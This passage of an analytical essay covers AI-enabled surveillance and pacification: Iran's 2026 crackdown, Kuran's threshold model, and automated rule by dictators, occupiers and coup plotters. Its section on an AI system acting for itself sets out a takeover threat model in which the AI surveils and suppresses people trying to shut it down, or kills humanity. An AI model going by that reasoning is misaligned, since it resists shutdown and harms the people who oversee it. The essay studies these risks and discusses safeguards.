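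Estimates of the number killed differ by a factor of more than ten. The Iranian government puts it at 3,117. Iran Human Rights has identified more than 4,200 of the dead by name, including at least 281 people under 18, and calls the total a minimum, according to Gooya News' *سازمان حقوق بشر ایران فهرست بیش از ۴۲۰۰ کشتهٔ اعتراضات دی‌ماه را* (2026). Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll "may have exceeded thirty thousand". The Jerusalem Post's *Iranians testify about regime murders of loved ones in Jan. massacres* gives estimates of 35,000 to 40,000.

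The official figure is certainly too low, because Iran Human Rights found 47 people who were not on the government's list even though local officials or state media had already announced their deaths. A list of names must also be incomplete, because the state cut communications and pressured families. But if 30,000 is right, about seven people died for every one investigators have named in eight months. That is possible, but there is much better evidence for a toll in the thousands. Even the government's figure would make this one of the deadliest crackdowns on protesters anywhere in recent decades.

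The Iranian state survived both the January protests and the death of its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whom Israeli and American airstrikes killed on 28 February. Courts have sentenced at least 121 people arrested over the protests to death, and in November the judiciary announced three more executions (Rad 2026, *Iran Executes Protest Detainees as Death Sentences Mount*). It is too early to say whether killing protesters has pacified the country, especially since a war followed within weeks.

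Iran is a poor test of what the best surveillance could do, because its new cameras were used to find women without headscarves rather than people planning a revolt. A system as thorough as Xinjiang's might have found some of the organisers. But identifying people would have been little help once millions were in the streets, because the government then needed forces willing to shoot.

### Why quiet can mislead the ruler

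Surveillance may also keep a ruler from seeing an uprising coming. Kuran's idea of preference falsification, the hiding of one's real views under pressure, helps explain why. In his account, people weigh the relief of saying what they think against the danger, which shrinks as more people speak out. Each person therefore has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before they join. Two countries can look equally calm even though one is close to revolution.

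The first two rows of this table follow an example of Kuran's, with ten people. The last two add an arrest and a shock:

| Situation | Each person's threshold | People who protest |
|---|---|---|
| One committed dissident | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 |
| One other person becomes slightly bolder | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 9 |
| The police then arrest the dissident in time | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 0 |
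| A shock makes everyone left slightly bolder | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 8 |

In the second row, the dissident protests, the bolder person joins, and each newcomer brings in the next. In the third row, a single arrest prevents all of this, as preventive repression is meant to do. But the ruler sees no protest and may conclude that people are content. He could then keep the policy that angers them, as China kept its lockdowns. If a fire or a rise in prices later lowers everyone's threshold a little, eight of the nine people protest, though none of them looked like an organiser the day before.

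Xu and Kuran seem to disagree about whether surveillance would help such a ruler. Xu argues that rulers can use it to learn what citizens really think, because people reveal so much online. Kuran's logic implies that people who know they are being watched will reveal less. Xu partly concedes this, and suggests that rulers can keep learning about people's views if they make repression less visible and publicise only a few cases as a warning. But deterrence works only if people believe that the police are watching, and people who believe this learn to hide their opinions, so a ruler has to trade deterrence against knowledge of what people think.

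Anastasopoulos and Lian call the pretence that the state sees everything the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is looking. They expect the fear it creates to collapse once people see the system make mistakes, as it did with Henan's red codes. But the fear may persist. People in Xinjiang surely know that the IJOP makes mistakes, but a system that sends people to camps by mistake is no less frightening.

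Better AI might get round some of this self-censorship by looking for anger in behaviour that people don't think to disguise, such as what they read or how they react when an official speaks. It could also notice the first small gatherings and alert the police within minutes, which would matter most in the hours before a protest grows. But a person's threshold is harder to detect than his opinion, because he may not know it himself. After the Berlin Wall fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a revolution. Kuran reports that 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. A program that read every letter in Leipzig in the summer of 1989 would have found plenty of complaints, but few of the writers knew they would be marching in October.

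## What this means for regimes, occupiers, coup plotters and AI systems

How far automated surveillance and strikes can get a ruler depends on whether he wants a population's work, its obedience, its land or only its absence. The people who marched through Leipzig on a Monday night in October 1989 went back to work on Tuesday, and East Germany's rulers needed them to. A ruler whose mines, factories and army ran without people would not have needed them, and might not have cared what they thought as long as they left the machines alone.

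### Guarding the mines and ignoring the people

Writers on AI disagree about whether such a ruler could ignore a hostile population. Some think military power will soon stop depending on popularity. In their account, guns made large armies of ordinary men more useful than knights, so rulers had to please the people who filled those armies and paid for them. Rulers with robot soldiers would no longer need that support. A state would have to hold only the mines, power stations and factories needed to produce more robots, and it could let everyone else protest. Hackers and saboteurs would still be a danger, because a few of them can disrupt a large system.

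Their opponents reply that no number of robots could secure the mines against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was prepared to kill or expel it. Insurgents would choose where to attack and could keep him from using most of what he had seized, so he would still need people to accept his rule. The opponents add that a state that only wants a resource can usually get it more cheaply through a threat and a deal than through war.

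Some invented numbers show why both sides have a point. Suppose a country of ten million people has 50 essential sites, and guarding each one takes 200 robots. The ruler needs 10,000 robots for the sites, an eighth of the 80,000 that would police the whole country in the earlier example. But roads, pipelines and power lines connect the sites. Guarding 5,000 kilometres of them with one robot every 100 metres takes another 50,000, which brings the total to 60,000, or three quarters of the number needed to police the whole country.

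Oil producers differ in how much they depend on the local population. Equatorial Guinea pumps nearly all its oil from under the sea, so its government has never needed villagers' goodwill to extract it. In Iraq, saboteurs kept the main northern export pipeline shut for most of the four years after the 2003 invasion, although the United States had well over 100,000 troops in the country. An industry that makes robots from raw materials would have sites and suppliers in many places, so it would be more like the pipeline than the offshore fields.

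The argument's historical evidence is weaker than its logic. Pikemen, longbowmen and guns had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, but most of Europe did not become democratic for another three or four centuries. Both sides agree that a ruler could hold the mines by killing or driving out everyone nearby, so much of their disagreement is about how much violence a ruler would use.

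### Rulers who no longer need workers

How a ruler treats a resisting population may depend on what its people are worth to him alive. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten those in power through votes or revolt. AI that did most jobs would remove the first reason. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that needing soldiers and workers gave states a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights.

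Both pairs of arguments use the example of oil states, whose governments live off a resource instead of their citizens' work. In those states, fear of revolt can be reason enough for a government to look after its people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. The two countries had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Deaths of young children in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, but in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Oman's sultan had come to power during a rebellion and had good reason to buy loyalty. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists Oman among the oil states whose citizens mostly live in abject poverty, but these figures make that hard to believe.

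Drago and Laine doubt that rulers would keep making concessions as Oman did. They expect AI surveillance and autonomous drones to make rulers much less afraid of revolt, and a ruler who makes concessions out of fear can take them back when the fear passes. If they are right, pacification would take away both people's freedom to protest and the ruler's last selfish reason to pay for clinics.

Rulers may also have unselfish reasons to share wealth. Norway shares its oil money widely, partly because it was a stable democracy before it found oil. A fully automated economy might also be so rich that keeping everyone comfortable would cost a ruler very little. But people would then depend on the ruler's generosity and have no way to make him provide for them.

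### Where pacification becomes mass killing

A ruler with no use for a population might also decide to get rid of it. The model of conflict in *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) predicts that mass killings are most likely where natural resources bring in a lot of money, society is polarised, institutions limit how groups can share that money, and labour is unproductive. The paper's data on countries and ethnic groups supported the prediction about oil, gas and diamonds.

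Automation can remove rulers' economic reason not to kill or expel a group they dislike. As a simplified example, suppose a country of ten million people must share $10 billion a year in resource income equally, and the rulers dislike a group of four million, which receives $4 billion. If each member's work brings the rulers' own group $2,000 a year in taxes and profits, the rulers' group gains $8 billion a year, more than the $4 billion it gives up. If automation cuts the $2,000 to $200, the rulers' group gains only $0.8 billion and still gives up $4 billion. The example leaves out conscience, law and fear of foreign intervention, which may still restrain the rulers.

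Mass killing has often followed failed attempts to pacify a population. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) examines 147 wars between 1945 and 2000. It defines mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 non-combatants by a government or armed group within a five-year period. Mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in others, and much more likely again when the guerrillas had strong civilian support or seriously threatened the government. Governments in those wars can't easily separate fighters from civilians, and some stopped trying and killed civilians on a large scale.

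Indiscriminate violence has defeated a few insurgencies. Downes uses the Boer War in *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* to examine when it can. But Britain sent almost 450,000 soldiers to that war, whereas a fully automated force would need none.

A pacified population is still alive and in place but has stopped organising, so killing or expelling a population ends its resistance without pacifying it. Base rates, false positives and a lack of informers make pacification from a distance difficult for a ruler who wants to spare most people, but they don't protect anyone from a ruler who has decided to kill everyone in an area.

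Expelling a population may only move the resistance abroad. Rwanda's Hutu leaders drove out well over 100,000 Tutsi in the years after 1959, and an army led largely by the refugees' sons captured the country in 1994.

### An established regime

A dictator already in power has the best chance of real pacification. He has identity records, informers, courts and police in every district, so he can rely on preventive repression. Sania and colleagues, reviewing research on authoritarian rule, conclude that such rule lasts when preventive repression is combined with subtler controls. Automated surveillance suits this approach well, since the ruler may seldom need the armed machines. His opponents can adapt most easily by keeping quiet, which gives him most of what he wants.

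He also has to worry about insiders. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) follows the political scientist Milan Svolik in distinguishing two main dangers to dictators, revolutions and palace coups. By Svolik's count, insiders removed about two thirds of the dictators who lost power unconstitutionally in the decades after the Second World War. According to War Room (2024), the US Army War College's online journal, totalitarian regimes are likely to want autonomous weapons partly because their own soldiers might challenge them, and partly because shrinking populations are making recruits scarce.

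A force of machines would protect a dictator from a general whose power comes from his men. But somebody has to manage the force day to day, and that person could become more dangerous to the dictator than any general. The dictator could divide control among several rivals, but they would then have to cooperate in an emergency. If he kept all the control himself, nobody could use the force if he fell ill. His death would be a bigger problem because control would have to pass to somebody else immediately, and everyone around him knows this. To keep a population pacified for decades, the regime would have to get through at least one such handover.

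How much a dictator needs the population varies from country to country, depending on where his income comes from. If it comes from factory exports, he needs workers to turn up and do the job properly, and it's hard to tell from camera footage whether someone is working slowly on purpose or is just tired. He needs much less from the population if his income comes from oil, or eventually from AI.

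### A foreign occupier

Identifying opponents is hardest for a foreign occupier, who usually has poor records and few informers. According to Military Strategy Magazine, only Soviet intervention kept Afghanistan's unpopular communist government in power for ten years. Soviet troops never pacified the countryside, where rebels received weapons and shelter through Pakistan. The government outlasted the Soviet withdrawal by three years, then fell within months of losing Moscow's aid. Robots would have saved thousands of Soviet conscripts' lives and might have let the occupation continue much longer, but they would not have closed the Pakistani border or identified which villagers were lying to Soviet officers.

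Occupiers have usually made up for their lack of local knowledge by ruling through local people. Around 1900, about 1,000 senior civil servants, nearly all British, could supervise India's almost 300 million people because Indians did most of the work below them. Local officials know the people they govern, but they can refuse orders, and rebels can kill them. An occupier who replaced these officials with machines would no longer face refusals but would lose the officials' knowledge.

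An occupier gains less than a dictator from replacing soldiers who might refuse orders, since foreign troops already have fewer ties to the crowd. It gains more from having no casualties of its own to explain at home. An elected government could then keep an occupation going for as long as voters tolerated the expense and the news from it. Gartzke suggests that the occupied might respond by attacking the occupier's civilians, so voters might still feel at risk.

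Many foreign powers don't want to occupy anything. Some who expect robots to make consent unnecessary argue that modern wars aim only to destroy an enemy's air defences and weapons factories, and that aircraft can return whenever the enemy rebuilds them. Their critics answer that bombing can limit what a state does abroad without changing who rules it. Iran's experience so far supports the critics, since the state survived the strikes that killed its supreme leader in February 2026. But a power that only wants to be safe from missiles may be content to limit what the state does abroad, which doesn't require pacifying anyone.

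### A small group seizing power

In March 1920 a German official named Wolfgang Kapp and a group of officers seized Berlin with a few thousand men. The regular army would not fight them. But the central bank refused to give Kapp money, many civil servants ignored him, and a general strike cut off the city's water, electricity and trams. He fled after four days.

Kapp's soldiers obeyed him, but his coup failed because civilians refused to work for him. Forethought warns that this defence could disappear too, because plotters could replace strikers with AI workers, and later replace their own supporters in the same way. How soon that becomes possible depends on the job. AI systems can already do much office work, so a coup leader today might keep parts of a ministry running without its staff. He would have much more trouble running the waterworks, where someone has to repair the pumps in person.

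The greatest danger to a coup in its first hours is normally that subordinates will refuse orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says that South Korean commanders who refused orders in December 2024 probably prevented something worse, though Chenoweth gives the unions more credit. If the president had commanded a loyal automated force, the unions, the voters and parliament would have had to stop him without help from the army.

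A coup is much easier to automate than a long occupation. Identifying opponents hardly matters during the coup itself, because the plotters need to hold a few buildings and data centres and detain some well-known people, whose names and addresses are easy to find. Their opponents have also had no time to adapt.

If a coup succeeds, the plotters have to run a country with the old state's cameras and records, but officials and citizens who have not yet learned to fear the new rulers may test them all at once. A dictator of twenty years benefits from people's belief that resistance is hopeless, while plotters have to create that belief within weeks, probably through conspicuous violence. Kuran's threshold model implies that one visible failure could bring out a crowd.

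### An AI system acting for itself

The most speculative case is an AI system that takes control for its own purposes. It would need electricity, chips and repairs, though not taxes or admiration. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, says AI systems could do without people once they and their machines could go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely, even if every human dropped dead. Cotra thinks this is plausible within five to ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debates the forecast with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who thinks AI might never reach that point. They disagree partly about how quickly humanoid robots will improve, and partly about tacit knowledge, know-how that skilled workers have never written down.

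Until then, an AI system in control would depend on human workers as much as any dictator does. It could try to rule through existing institutions. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares this to Francisco Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire, in which a few hundred Spaniards captured the emperor Atahualpa in an afternoon and used the empire's own chain of command for their purposes. The analogy fits the seizure of power well but what came after less well. Pizarro also relied on thousands of local allies. In 1536 a huge revolt trapped the Spaniards in Cuzco for months, and an Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572, forty years after Atahualpa's capture.

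A self-sufficient AI system would need nothing from people except that they not interfere. The main threat to it might be people trying to shut it down or build a rival. If one person in 100,000 were trying, that would be 80,000 people in a world of eight billion. A program that wrongly flagged just 0.1% of everyone else would flag about eight million. A human ruler has reason to avoid so many mistakes because he needs some of those people and fears the anger of the rest, while a self-sufficient AI system would have only the anger to consider.

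*But why would the AI kill us?* argues that killing everyone sounds much easier for an AI than building surveillance that could reliably stop clever people who were trying to subvert it. If that is right, the difficulty of pacifying people makes a hostile AI more dangerous to humanity, because its alternative to controlling people would be to kill them all.

Other writers think the outcome is more open. According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, two of the main reasons people might die are that killing could help AI systems take or keep power, and that the systems' industrial growth could make the planet unlivable. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin replies that people would fight back rather than die passively as a side effect of industry. Levin therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He estimates a 63% chance that superintelligent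 AI kills less than 1% of humanity and an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, which leaves 29% for the death of nearly everyone. These are guesses, and they depend on the system's goals, which nobody knows. Even a slight concern for people might be enough for it to spare them if that required little sacrifice.

An AI system would have no human soldiers to disobey it, but it might have to rely on other AI systems or copies of itself. Whether those would stay loyal is also unknown.

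### Which limits remain

| Who is in control | Identifying opponents | Adaptation by opponents | Refusal by subordinates | Need for people's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established regime | Easiest, with records, informers and police | Silence, slow work, sudden mass protest | Officials and technicians; later, whoever manages the machines | High if it lives off workers, low if it lives off oil or AI |
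| Foreign occupier | Hardest | Shelter across borders, killing informers, attacks on civilians | Local officials more than its own troops | High if it wants to govern, very low if it only bombs |
| Small group seizing power | Matters little at first | Little time for it at first | The greatest danger, unless the force is automated | Very high in the first weeks |
| AI system acting for itself | Hard, but mistakes may not matter to it | Hidden attempts to shut it down or build a rival | Other AI systems, perhaps | High until it is self-sufficient, then none |

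### Soldiers first or workers first

Full automation may never happen, or may come in stages over many years. Militaries are still testing humanoid robots. According to the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* (August 2026), the company Foundation had already tried some robot soldiers in Ukraine and planned to start front-line tests with the US military within months. For now, every ruler has only partial automation, in which machines do some of the watching and fighting and people do nearly everything else.

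The order in which machines replace soldiers and workers could matter as much as when they do. If they replace soldiers first, a ruler can shoot at crowds without worrying about mutiny, but he still needs those people to work. They can go on strike, and he has to keep most of them alive and reasonably healthy. If machines replace workers first, people lose their wages and the power to strike, but soldiers can still refuse to fire on them. People are weakest once machines have replaced both.

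Partial automation is therefore most useful to a ruler in the first weeks of a takeover, when he can live off stockpiles and needs to control only a few places. Over decades, the people who supply and repair the machines have some leverage over him. Full automation would reduce that leverage, but he would then depend completely on his machines. He would still face hijacking, a disputed succession and the machines' own behaviour, dangers that protesters can't easily exploit. Cotra thinks that if every country eventually relied wholly on an automated military, AI systems would be able to take over the world trivially.

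### Proposed safeguards

Most proposals try to restore some of the restraint that soldiers and workers used to provide. Forethought suggests that legislatures limit how much autonomous force one person can command, require several people to authorise its use, and require geofencing, which stops a weapon from working outside a set area. The executive can rescind the Pentagon's current directive on autonomous weapons without asking Congress.

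Requiring several people to approve an order works only if the ruler can't choose them. Suppose three of five officials must agree before anyone can use the force at home, and each has an independent 10% chance of approving an illegal order. The order goes through less than 1% of the time. If the ruler fills the five posts with loyalists who each have a 90% chance of approving the order, it goes through 99% of the time.

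Forethought also wants governments to log their use of AI and automatically report suspicious behaviour to courts or legislators. This could be more effective than monitoring human officials, because software can record everything it does. But the logs are of little use if the courts answer to the ruler. Forethought also wants developers to search their models for secret loyalties and to design security that even their own senior executives can't bypass. These measures have to be in place before AI becomes useful to plotters, since people who have seized power are unlikely to add them.

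Another proposal, from Forethought, is that AI researchers form a coalition and refuse to work on certain uses of AI. They have a good deal of bargaining power now because governments and AI companies still need them, but they would lose it if AI took over AI research.

Economic safeguards aim to preserve everyone else's bargaining power. Drago and Laine want developers to favour technology that helps people earn a living over technology that replaces them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes taxing the use of AI soon, while governments still have a reason to care about their citizens. But such a tax could give the state plenty of money that doesn't come from workers, which is what makes oil states independent of their people. The tax protects citizens only if they also keep control over how the government spends the revenue.

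Few of these measures would do much for people under an established dictatorship, because the ruler would have to impose them on himself. They would also do little for people under a foreign occupier, since geofencing that stops an army from using its robots at home leaves it free to use them abroad. The safeguards that Anthropic refused to drop also ruled out mass surveillance only of US citizens, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). International rules could cover everyone else, but CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration on military AI in early 2026.
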